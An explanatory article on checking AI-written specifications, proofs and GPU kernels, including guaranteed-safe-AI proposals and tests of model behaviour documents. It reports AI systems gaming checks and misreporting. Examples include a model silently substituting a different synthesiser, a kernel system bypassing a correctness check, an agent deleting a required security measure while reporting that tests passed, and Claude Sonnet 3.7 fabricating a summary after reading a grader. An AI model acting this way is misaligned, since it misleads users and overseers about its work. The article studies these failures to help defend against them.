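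LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) describes how Sam Aaron, who develops software for making music with code, puts this into practice. He has AI build rough prototypes, uses each one for a while and then throws it away. Using a prototype gives him richer feedback than imagining it would, and he can try odd ideas he would once have dismissed. He then designs the real program himself and builds it slowly.

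Faster proofs would make this kind of revision more practical, because a team that changes its specification after each trial has to prove the program again. That could once have taken months, but agents updated the xv6 proof in less than a day each time.

However, a running program can mislead people too. Aaron once asked a model to run SuperCollider, a music synthesiser, inside a web browser. Half an hour later he had a demonstration that made sounds. The task had proved too hard for the model, which had built a different synthesiser without telling him. Someone who only listened to the demonstration might have believed it was SuperCollider.

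Trying a program works best for finding problems that people can see or hear and that happen often. Someone trying a staff directory might notice within minutes that it should list people by surname. They are much less likely to notice that the order of the names reveals salaries, or that the program fails on a leap day.

### Compared with reading code

Code reviewers also miss many faults. LeadDev cites 2008 research by Capers Jones, which found that formal software inspections caught 60 to 65% of hidden defects, while most forms of testing caught about 30%. Kemerer and Paulk also found that careful review caught somewhat more than half.

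The 49% in Kaufman and Murali's study is only a little worse than the result for inspectors, but the tasks are very different. An inspector has to find an unknown number of faults in hundreds of lines. The programmers judged whether one short assertion was correct, so random guessing would have caught about half of the incorrect ones. They did better than chance overall because they rejected only 26% of the correct ones.

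A fair comparison should also consider how people review code in practice. Formal inspection is too slow for most teams to use on everything that AI now writes for them. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told LeadDev that people who review code all day get tired and start approving everything. A reader judging 20 lines of specification can give each line far more attention.

A short specification is also quick enough for several people to read. If each reader independently catches 49% of mistakes, three would catch 87%. But if one objection were enough to reject a specification, they would reject 59% of correct ones. Readers also often miss the same mistakes. If three readers each had a 10% chance of noticing the fault in the common-elements assertion, they would find it only 27% of the time, while a single test with the lists [1,1,2] and [1,4] would expose it.

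## What changes when AI writes the specification as well?

A machine-checked proof can show that a program meets its formal specification even if the specification doesn't describe what somebody wanted. A person writing a specification has to think about each requirement. If an AI instead translates a sentence or two of ordinary language into a formal specification, which researchers call *autoformalisation*, nobody may have thought about some of the requirements.

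An AI that writes the specification, the code and the proof can also make its work easier by requiring less of the code. If asked to remove duplicates from a list, it could specify only that no value appears twice in the result, write a function that always returns an empty list, and prove that function correct. The proof would be valid even though the function discards the user's data.

### Three questions about verified code

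Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, break the claim that AI-written code is "verified" into three questions:

1. Did the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the proof refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

Their example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. Suppose an AI correctly defines what "largest" means and names the definition `MaxCorrect`, but leaves it out of the function's contract. Dafny then has no postcondition to check, so it will accept the function even if it returns the wrong number.

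Now suppose the contract does mention `MaxCorrect`, but the definition is too weak. In Dafny, it could look like this:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) { result >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The word `ensures` introduces a postcondition, which here requires the result to satisfy `MaxCorrect`. Every number from 0 upwards does. Given [5,3,7], the function returns 0, and Dafny correctly reports that it meets its contract. The proof now refers to the specification, but the specification doesn't require the result to be the largest number.

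Vempaty and colleagues measured how often the first two answers differ by having Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for three collections of exercises, with ten attempts at each exercise. They used a method that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025. The last two rows of the table are shares of the programs that Dafny accepted.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
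| Dafny accepted the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| It had a postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| A postcondition referred to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Claude was imitating the example in its instructions, where the function had no postcondition and a main routine listed a few tests. Dafny assumes that tests written this way will pass, and the program checks them only when it runs. For about 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs, Dafny had therefore proved little more than that the function finishes and does nothing illegal, such as reading past the end of a list. Most of the programs were still right, but the evidence for that came almost entirely from the exercises' basic tests, which 93% of all the HumanEval attempts passed.

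The 1.9% is easy to misread because, as Vempaty and colleagues point out, a missing reference doesn't show that a specification is vacuous. If a function should double a number, the postcondition `result == 2 * x` is complete, but it fails their check because it doesn't use a separately defined term. The check would pass a postcondition that uses such a term even if the term's definition is always true. The 5.3% is more informative, because a function with no postcondition has no specified constraint on its result.

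Vempaty and colleagues also built VCG, a system that rejects any component whose contract doesn't refer to the specification. They tested it on two collections of Rust programming exercises. Of the programs that passed every check, 124 of 1,080 in one collection (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 in the other (14.8%) still failed hidden tests. One likely cause is specifications that left out part of the exercise. A faulty translation from Dafny to Rust or a mistake in the tests could also cause these failures, and the totals don't show how many failures each one caused.

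### Training a model against weak contracts

A model can learn to exploit weak specifications if it is rewarded during training for passing the verifier. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small open model to write Dafny programs that meet given contracts. A program earned the full reward if Dafny verified it and a small one if it only compiled. Over about 200,000 calls to the verifier, the average reward on tasks outside the training set rose from 0.022 to as much as 0.581.

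Tan then examined the model's answers to five of these tasks. One was a puzzle about packing cowbells, whose contract required only that the result be at least 0, and the model returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the contract required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a function that came with the task, and the model simply called that function.

Tan treats both answers as ways of exploiting the contract, but they would affect a user very differently. The farm contract specifies the right answer for every input, so the user gets a correct program. Calling the supplied function is a problem only for training, because the model learns nothing about writing algorithms. With the cowbell contract, the user gets a useless program with a valid proof.

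Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from weak contracts. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 tasks for difficulty, for how faithfully the contract matched the description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Only 1,149 passed the filter. A new training run on these tasks reached an average reward of 0.247 on tasks outside the training set and ended at 0.097. This fits the suspicion that the model had been exploiting weak contracts, but the filter also removed easy tasks, which alone would lower the reward. Later, a larger model solved 31% of the filtered tasks when it had four attempts and could read Dafny's error messages.

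The model in these experiments had to accept the contracts it was given. If a model also wrote its own contracts for the same reward, writing weak ones would probably be the easiest way to earn it.

### When Lean checks something other than the paper

Mathematicians face a similar gap when the Lean code that comes with a paper doesn't state the paper's main theorem, as with about 38 OpenAI papers. One example from Xena is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960. The paper's main result covers the full conjecture, but the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is impressive but doesn't cover the whole conjecture.

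Even when the code states the right theorem, it may not follow the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof to put into Lean. The proof rewrites the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because when x is 0 the original equals 1 and the rewritten form equals −1. ChatGPT used the correct form, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who heard only that Lean had checked the proof might have trusted the false version.

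Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. In one lemma, the paper bounds the size of a solution using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows the final theorem is correct, and they don't say that the paper is wrong.

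Someone who cares only about the final theorem can ignore these differences, just as a program's user can ignore which algorithm it uses. But a mathematician might build new work on the paper's four-derivative bound, believing that Lean had checked it. Every result that others will rely on needs its own statement in Lean, and somebody has to compare that statement with the paper.

A statement can also match its source and still not be what people wanted. The Navier–Stokes question has carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". People can't use Lean to settle a dispute about which problem the prize was for.

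### Why no translator can always be faithful

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can translate every mathematical text faithfully, however capable it becomes. Their example is an imaginary textbook. It describes a list of equations, chooses one, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which that equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r as 1/(n + 1) and remarks that, obviously,

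(r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1

This is true of any number r. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest n without one, so r doesn't exist and the remark doesn't refer to any number. A faithful translator would have to refuse to translate it.

Suppose the equation is x + y = n, which always has a solution (x = n, y = 0). The textbook's n then doesn't exist. An AI can still write Lean code that compiles, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The code therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean confirms that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1, even though the statement is about a number that the textbook failed to define.

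The mistake is easy to see with x + y = n, but some equations are much harder. To be right every time, the translator would need a general method for deciding whether such an n exists. Research on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a way to tell whether equations like these have whole-number solutions, shows that no such method exists once the equations have enough unknowns. The task is even harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem.

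The argument is sound, but it concerns a translator that must handle every possible text. It doesn't show how often ordinary specifications contain a trap like this, and human translators have no general method either. A translator could also decline when it is unsure, or add the missing assumption ("if there is such an n") and ask the author whether that was intended. Bastounis and colleagues would not count a changed statement as a faithful translation, but someone reading a specification is far better off with a visible assumption than a hidden 0. They regard building an AI that reliably refuses when it should as a major open problem.

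Xena, writing a month later, is less concerned about the practical side. The first of the post's four tests for a Lean project is whether the main statement in Lean matches the one in the paper. According to Xena, a mathematician who knows Lean can usually check this easily, although long definitions can make it hard.

Large-scale translation has sometimes gone badly. As Bastounis and colleagues recount, Meta announced in spring 2026 that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. According to Meta's paper, 56% of the target statements in one of the books had been translated. Lean user Jack McCarthy looked for these translations and could not find one without a fatal error. Another user, Brian Nugent, found that the statements the AI had proved in an algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Lean's shared library. Meta had used other AI models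 to check that the translations were faithful, but they missed the errors that people found.

### Testing a specification on wrong answers

Several automatic checks can expose a bad specification, and some need no code. Lahiri describes one that uses only examples of inputs and outputs:

1. Collect some inputs with their right outputs.
2. Check that the specification accepts every right output. If it does, it is *sound* on these examples.
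3. Change each right output to produce wrong ones.
4. Count the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects. This is its *completeness* score.

The function that finds the largest number in a list shows how the scores work. Suppose the examples are [5,3,7], with right answer 7, and [−4,−2], with right answer −2. To keep the table short, the wrong answers (0, 5, 8 and −1) are all for the first list.

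| Postcondition: the result is | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything | 7 and −2 | none | 0% |
| at least 0 | 7 | −1 | 25% |
| in the list | 7 and −2 | 0, 8 and −1 | 75% |
| at least as large as every number in the list | 7 and −2 | 0, 5 and −1 | 75% |
| in the list and at least as large as every number in it | 7 and −2 | all four | 100% |

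The weak version of `MaxCorrect`, in the second row, fails both tests. It accepts three wrong answers, and it rejects the right answer for a list of negative numbers. If both examples had contained only positive numbers, they would not have revealed the second fault.

These checks are simple to run on Python assertions, but Dafny specifications can contain conditions on infinitely many values, which a computer can't try one by one. Lahiri and others therefore developed ways to evaluate these specifications symbolically for particular inputs. When they applied the scores to specifications that experts had labelled, they found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that the experts had missed.

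VeriContest, a set of 946 programming-competition problems in Rust, includes a similar check called Post2Exe, which turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on right and wrong answers. VeriContest also compares the AI's precondition with its own. This matters because a precondition that no input can meet makes a specification vacuous, however strict the postcondition is.

Vempaty and colleagues applied these checks to 1,316 of VCG's programs for VeriContest problems. All of them had passed Dafny's verification and the hidden tests, so the code was probably right. Only 535 (41%) also passed VeriContest's checks on the specification. The checks are strict, since a harmless difference in the precondition may cause a failure. Even so, someone who read only the specifications would often have got a poor account of what the code did.

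These scores still depend on people. Somebody has to confirm that the example answers are right, and the wrong answers have to resemble mistakes that programs really make. Sometimes a person also has to decide whether an altered answer is wrong. If the right output for the duplicates function is [1,2,3,4], a tool may reverse it to [4,3,2,1]. The keep-one specification accepts the reversed list, which lowers its completeness score. Accepting it is a fault only if the user cares about order, and no test can reveal whether they do. In Lahiri's words, there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

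### Comparing independent specifications

Another check is to have two AIs formalise the same request separately, then use a prover to try to show that each version implies the other. Comparing the text would be useless because one informal sentence can have several correct formal versions, as *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) notes. For example, "No value appears twice" could become a comparison of lengths or a count of each value. In *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues present BEq+, an automatic score for formal statements that correlates strongly with human judgement. They also published 3,752 annotated examples for testing such scores.

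*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) uses independent formalisations to find programming tasks whose tests contradict their descriptions. Such tasks are dangerous because a coding agent may follow the tests instead of the description. In one case, an agent deleted a security measure that the description required it to keep, then reported that all the tests passed.

In SpecGuard, one AI reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean. A second AI translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the specification and the translated tests and tries to prove that no program can satisfy both.

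Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on tasks from real software projects after altering the tests to contradict the descriptions. With GPT-5.6 Sol in all three roles, SpecGuard proved a conflict in 51% of the tasks, wrongly reported no conflict in 8%, and gave no verdict in 35%. When they asked the same model directly whether there was a conflict and took the majority of five answers, it missed 40% of the conflicts, but it raised fewer false alarms than SpecGuard on unaltered tasks (2% compared with 6%). Of 22 conflicts that had arisen naturally in public projects, SpecGuard detected nine, eight of them with a proof.

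They then inspected 60 of the proofs by hand and judged 52 faithful to the task and its tests. In the other eight, Lean had proved a conflict between two formal texts, at least one of which misrepresented the original.

When two specifications disagree, someone has to say which is right, and an example makes this easier. If one AI chose the keep-one reading and another chose the drop-all reading, a tool can find a list for which the two give different results and show the user both, much as TiCoder does with programs. Agreement is harder to interpret. All three AIs in each SpecGuard run were the same model, so they may share the same misunderstandings. If two copies of a model both assume that a list never contains negative numbers, their specifications will agree on that point even if the assumption is wrong.

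### Translating back into prose

A person who can't read Lean or Dafny can ask an AI to translate the specification into ordinary language, then compare the translation with the original request. For the weak contract for finding the largest number, an accurate translation would be "the result is not negative". The person could easily see that this doesn't require the result to be the largest number.

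But the AI may not produce that sentence. The definition is called `MaxCorrect`, and a model that relies on the name might write "returns the largest number in the list". A model that has seen the original request might repeat that request. Giving the definition a neutral name and hiding the request would remove both clues, but the translation could still be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues object that translating back raises the same faithfulness problem in the other direction. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment did worse when an English comment left out a requirement, so an inaccurate summary may be worse than none.

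Translating a formal specification back into ordinary language is therefore better for finding faults than for approving the specification. A strange sentence in the translation gives the reader a reason to look at the formal version, but a sensible one is only weak evidence that the formal version is correct.

Learning to read the formal version may take less time than people expect. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes checking AI-written Lean versions of research papers. Taylor had little programming experience and reports being probably the worst student in a Lean course, but found about ten hours of classes enough to check these versions confidently. For some work, Taylor guides the definitions and statements and lets the AI write the Lean code. This is only one mathematician's report, and Taylor already knew what the papers contained. Checking a specification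 for an unfamiliar system is harder, and confidence was a poor guide to accuracy among the programmers Kaufman and Murali tested.

### What a successful proof shows about the statement

A proof can't establish that its statement means what people intended, but it provides some evidence by ruling out mistakes that would make the statement false, such as allowing 0 in Fermat's Last Theorem.

Suppose an AI writes formal versions of 100 true theorems and gets 20 wrong. Ten of the wrong versions are false, and ten are true but too weak. If a prover proves everything that can be proved, it will prove the 80 right versions and the ten weak ones. The share of wrong statements falls from 20% of those written to 11% of those proved, and all the remaining wrong statements are too weak.

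This evidence is weaker if the AI is allowed to change a statement whenever its proof fails. The AI might correct the ten false versions, but it might also weaken them until they can be proved. In the worst case, all 100 versions would have proofs and 20 would still be wrong. Freezing the statement before the proof search begins prevents this.

For software, a proof is weaker evidence that the specification is correct, because the AI can also choose the code. A function that returns 0 can easily satisfy a weak specification. The evidence is stronger when the code already existed and people had reason to trust it, because the proof will fail if the specification wrongly forbids something the code does.

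In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a flawed statement whose flaw a proof could not expose. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis wrote a Lean version for even numbers from 6 upwards that, in effect, requires the sum of the two primes minus the even number to equal 0. On natural numbers, Lean's subtraction stops at 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the statement for 20, and for every other even number from 6 upwards.

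The proof passed all six kernel checks in an online version of Comparator, Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs. It used no extra axioms, so listing its axioms would not have revealed the trick, but trying numbers did so immediately. Of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tested, 3 + 3 gave the right total only for 6.

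## Can the method cover trained models and the products of AI research?

AI also builds the tools and products of AI research, such as faster code for training, new training methods and trained models. How much of what people want from these can a specification state?

| Product | What a formal specification can require | What people still have to measure or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical kernel | The same result as a reference program on every input | Speed and rounding |
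| Training method | That the program follows the method's equations | Whether it produces better models |
| Model with a narrow job, such as steering | That it stays within set limits, given a description of its surroundings | Whether the description is right |
| General assistant | Single limits, such as which files it may open | Whether it is helpful and honest |

### Kernels have a reference to match

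A *kernel* in this field is a small program for a graphics chip, unrelated to the kernel of an operating system or a proof checker. Vu and Tan (2026) explain in *RACER* that a few dozen mathematical operations account for nearly all the computation in a language model. Programmers keep rewriting the kernels for these operations to suit new chips and number formats. Almost every operation already has a trusted version, usually in the machine-learning library PyTorch, so a new kernel has a reference program to match.

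In February 2025 Sakana AI announced an AI system that it said wrote kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. Outsiders couldn't confirm the speeds. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check. Import AI (2025) credits the discovery to a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels, so reading the implementation helped in this case.

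Researchers at Sakana later built a new system and ran it on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard set of kernel exercises. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that the system's kernels were on average 3.13 times as fast as the originals, but only 1.49 times as fast once tasks with loopholes were excluded. In some of the excluded tasks, the right answers were tiny. If every right answer is about 0.00001 and the test tolerates errors of 0.0001, a kernel that always returns 0 will pass.

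Newer benchmarks are harder to cheat. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) runs kernels in a sandbox on random inputs and clears the chip's cache before each timed run so a kernel can't reuse earlier work. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts each kernel into a complete AI system and measures the whole system's speed and accuracy from separate processes. *CANN Bench* (2026) makes resistance to cheating part of its specification and gives credit for speed only if it can trace the measured time to the submitted kernel.

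In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of repair. One AI looks for ways to pass a checker without doing the task, and another patches the checker. Each patch must still accept known honest solutions, because a checker that rejected everything would be useless even though nobody could cheat it.

They tried this on 53 KernelBench tasks and then told three stronger models to cheat. The models succeeded in 51 to 93% of attempts before the repairs and 0 to 2% afterwards. Almost all of this drop came from moving the checker to a separate workspace. But when the models could read the checker's code, they still succeeded in 44 to 81% of attempts. The defence therefore depends partly on keeping that code secret, which a proof doesn't require.

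### From testing kernels to proving them

Even a kernel that wasn't written to game its tests can pass them and be wrong. Vu and Tan found 82 bugs in 2,408 kernels from 41 production libraries, and they estimate that even an ideal tester that compares outputs with a reference could have caught only 47.

Some bugs appear only for one exact value. For example, one kernel was supposed to keep only numbers further from zero than a threshold, normally 0.5, but it also kept numbers exactly at the threshold. Another kernel added its result to a piece of memory without first setting that memory to zero. A third produced the right output but also wrote past the end of it, in memory that no test checked.

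The hardest bugs to catch are smaller than the rounding errors that tests have to tolerate. One kernel stored r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is a variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. To recover v, it calculated 1/r² + ε, which equals v + 2ε, instead of 1/r² − ε. If v is 1 and ε is 0.00001, the result is 1.00002. Vu and Tan warn that such an error can build up over millions of training steps.

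Their tool, RACER, runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers and compares the resulting formulas. If one kernel calculates (x + y)² and the other calculates x² + 2xy + y², ordinary algebra shows that they agree for every x and y. RACER uses exact arithmetic, so any difference it finds is in the mathematics and not a rounding error. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) had presented an earlier checker as the first of this kind, but that checker detected only nine of the 82 bugs.

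In *LARK* (2026), Zhang, Nie and colleagues had AI agents prove in Lean that kernels match their PyTorch references on every input. The model GLM 5.3 proved this for 10 of 12 kernels that performed single operations, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved it for all five kernels that combined several. *ProofWright* (2025) showed that 74% of AI-written kernels for KernelBench's simplest tasks used memory safely, but could prove a match with the reference only for some very simple kernels.

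One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is a matrix multiplication kernel of about 300 lines. Many threads share a small area of memory, and each must wait for the others to finish reading before writing new data there. If the programmer leaves out the line that makes them wait, the kernel may still pass every test, because the threads may happen to finish in time on a particular chip. But the proof fails, and the failure shows where the missing line belongs.

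They also tried ten kernels from widely used software and proved nine. In the tenth, one thread could read a value while another was changing it. The program never used that value, so the conflict was harmless, but their system rejects every kernel with this kind of conflict.

People can use this system without reading the kernels, but they have to trust Lean, a description of the chip and its operations, and a Lean version of the PyTorch reference. Although an AI agent writes the Lean version of the reference and no proof covers it, people can review it once and reuse it for every later kernel that does the same job.

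The theorems also don't cover rounding, which is left to tests. They don't cover writes outside the output area either, so the kernel that wrote past the end of its output could satisfy them. The system rejects kernels that copy data in the background, although Vu and Tan list this among the usual ways to make kernels fast. Speed, the only reason to write a new kernel, still has to be measured, and an AI might try to cheat the measurement.

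### Training methods have only results

Suppose an AI invents a new way to adjust a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A specification can give the equation for each adjustment, and a proof can show that the program follows it. But people want the new training method because it produces better models with the same amount of computation. Only experiments can show that, and only for the data and model sizes tested.

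The score in such an experiment then serves as the specification, and it can be a weak one. Zeng and colleagues examined 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents that work at the command line, and found ways to cheat in 409 of them, or 22%. One task was to copy a disk image. An agent instead gave the original file a second name, and this passed the check because the "copy" existed and had the right contents. Any later change to the original would have changed the "copy" too.

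Hidden tests on new data reduce this risk, but they can't show that the method will work on a model a hundred times as large.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A trained model is an implementation made of billions of numbers. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a way to get guarantees about a system that contains such a model, even if nobody can interpret the model. They call it *guaranteed safe AI*, and it needs three things:

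- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* says which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in the world that the model describes, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

People audit the world model and the specification, and a small program checks the proof. The duplicates function needs no world model because its specification mentions only its input and output. A self-driving car needs one because whether it hits a pedestrian also depends on the brakes, the road and what the pedestrian does.

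The specification can apply to the whole car, which avoids some difficult definitions. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognise every pedestrian correctly, but engineers can define a collision. They can try to prove that the car avoids collisions even when its camera software makes mistakes, for example because a simpler backup system brakes in time.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

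(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

### Can anyone write the world model?

One objection is that the world is too complicated to describe accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions visible. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible.

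That last argument shows only that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside another neural network that nobody can read. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and readability may conflict when the model has to predict human behavior. They suggest listing everything a person might do and proving that the AI is safe in every case. This keeps the model readable, but a car may have to drive very slowly if it must allow for any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment.

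Even a simple environment requires a long description. A processor is far simpler than a city street, yet the xv6 project's description of its processor was 21,000 lines long and contained a mistake.

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone can prove a generally intelligent AI safe and points out that a proof based on today's physics might lose its relevance when physical theories change. The second point seems weaker, because present theories are extremely accurate in ordinary conditions and a specification can require the AI to stay within those conditions. But no one can determine from physics alone whether a new molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

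The safety specification is just as hard to write for a general assistant. Suppose it forbids a chatbot from giving harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

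A team could also use something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints. This might track harm well until somebody trained a chatbot to reduce complaints, because the chatbot could do so by discouraging people from complaining. Economists call this problem *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Narrower rules are more practical. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines for making DNA that provably can't produce certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Both would limit what a dangerous AI could do, without anyone having to define harm in general.

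### Extracting code from a model

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to highly capable AI that people can be sure of controlling. Under their proposal, even an AI that nobody understands would have to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends, so people could reject any action without a valid proof.

Tegmark would go further and avoid using the most powerful neural networks directly. In *Provably Safe AI*, he proposes that a network learn a task and then write what it has learned as an ordinary program with a proof. Tegmark explains that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio discovered a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the method down as code and then verify it, rather than put him in the rocket to steer it.

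Tegmark conjectures that the share of its knowledge a mind can write down keeps growing with intelligence, so a superintelligent AI could turn much of what it knows into verified code. Cats can't write down any of their knowledge, and people can write down a modest part. Tegmark offers no proof or experiment for the conjecture, and an AI might gain new knowledge faster than it finds ways to write it down.

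Extracting the code would not be enough for the many tasks that engineers can't formally specify. They can specify a successful rocket flight because a rocket has a target and a known set of forces. But they have no formal definition of a pedestrian, so if an AI turned its ability to recognise pedestrians into a million lines of ordinary code, they still couldn't prove the code correct.

### What the research covers in 2026

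Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical safety guarantees, for example in running energy networks. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks it.

ARIA's programme has since dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for this work because general models were improving faster than expected, as Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million for developing that AI went to tools for modelling and proof instead. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

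The first applications are now in cybersecurity. One idea is a firewall, proved correct, for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists funding of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. According to ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, teams will work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they have built. The projects involve ordinary programs with fairly clear specifications, so their success would reveal little about whether the method works for a general assistant.

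The programme still supports research on trained models with narrow tasks. One approach is to find a *certificate*, such as a function that gives every situation a danger score. Suppose the score starts below 1, the network's actions never raise it, and every crash has a score above 1. Then the network can never cause a crash in the world model. An AI can search for such a function, and a simpler program can check it, so nobody needs to understand how the network steers.

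Ammann expects proof to shift the burden of trust onto specifications and assumptions. The programme is funding tools that help people audit both by revealing edge cases and hidden assumptions. The plan also raises the question of whose preferences a specification should reflect when it sets an acceptable level of risk.

### Behaviour documents as specifications

Companies have written specifications in ordinary prose for general assistants, whose implementations nobody can read. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Both documents describe how the company wants its models to behave and what should take priority when instructions or values conflict.

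Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want. A document in ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets is at level 2. No proof checker can verify a model against such a document, so companies have to rely on tests.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for conflicts and ambiguities in these documents. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values, such as fairness and business success. They gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models differed substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

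Companies want different things from their models, so disagreement between their models doesn't show that a document is unclear. The results for OpenAI's models are better evidence, because the same Model Spec applies to all of them. Where those models disagreed strongly, frequent violations of the Model Spec were 5 to 13 times as common. The researchers traced some disagreements to conflicting principles, such as assuming that users have good intentions and refusing to help with something dangerous. AI judges agreed only moderately on which answers complied, so even a document that is easy to read can leave readers unsure what it requires.

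Other tests check whether models keep to what their users plainly intended. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model had to complete a set of written tasks, but the file for one task was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answer, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. This clearly violates the honesty that OpenAI and Anthropic both ask of their models.

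Every model tested behaved like this at least some of the time in most of the situations. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least often. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better. The study also compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewarded them for solving problems through reasoning. This training raised the rate of this behaviour by 32 to 170%. Telling the models not to exploit a particular weakness substantially reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

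Good results would be reassuring only if models behaved the same way outside the tests, but some of these models wrote that they might be under evaluation. Testing from outside also can't rule out every hidden behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone could give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

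## What is lost when nobody can explain how a component works?

Nobody can fully explain how a large trained model arrives at its answers. Ordinary AI-written code may end up just as unexplained because nobody has looked at it. If the specification is right and the code meets it, users get what they asked for. But knowing how a component works also helps with problems the specification doesn't cover.

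Suppose a specification requires a duplicate-removing function to handle lists of up to 10,000 numbers within a second, and the company later needs to clean a list of 100,000, which the specification doesn't cover. A programmer who knows that the function compares each number with all the earlier ones can predict that it may need 100 seconds, because ten times as many numbers require about 100 times as many comparisons. If the function uses a lookup table instead, ten seconds is a better guess. The programmer could also run the function on the longer list, since a slow test does no harm. But testing whether a bridge designed for 40 tonnes can carry 60 could make it collapse.

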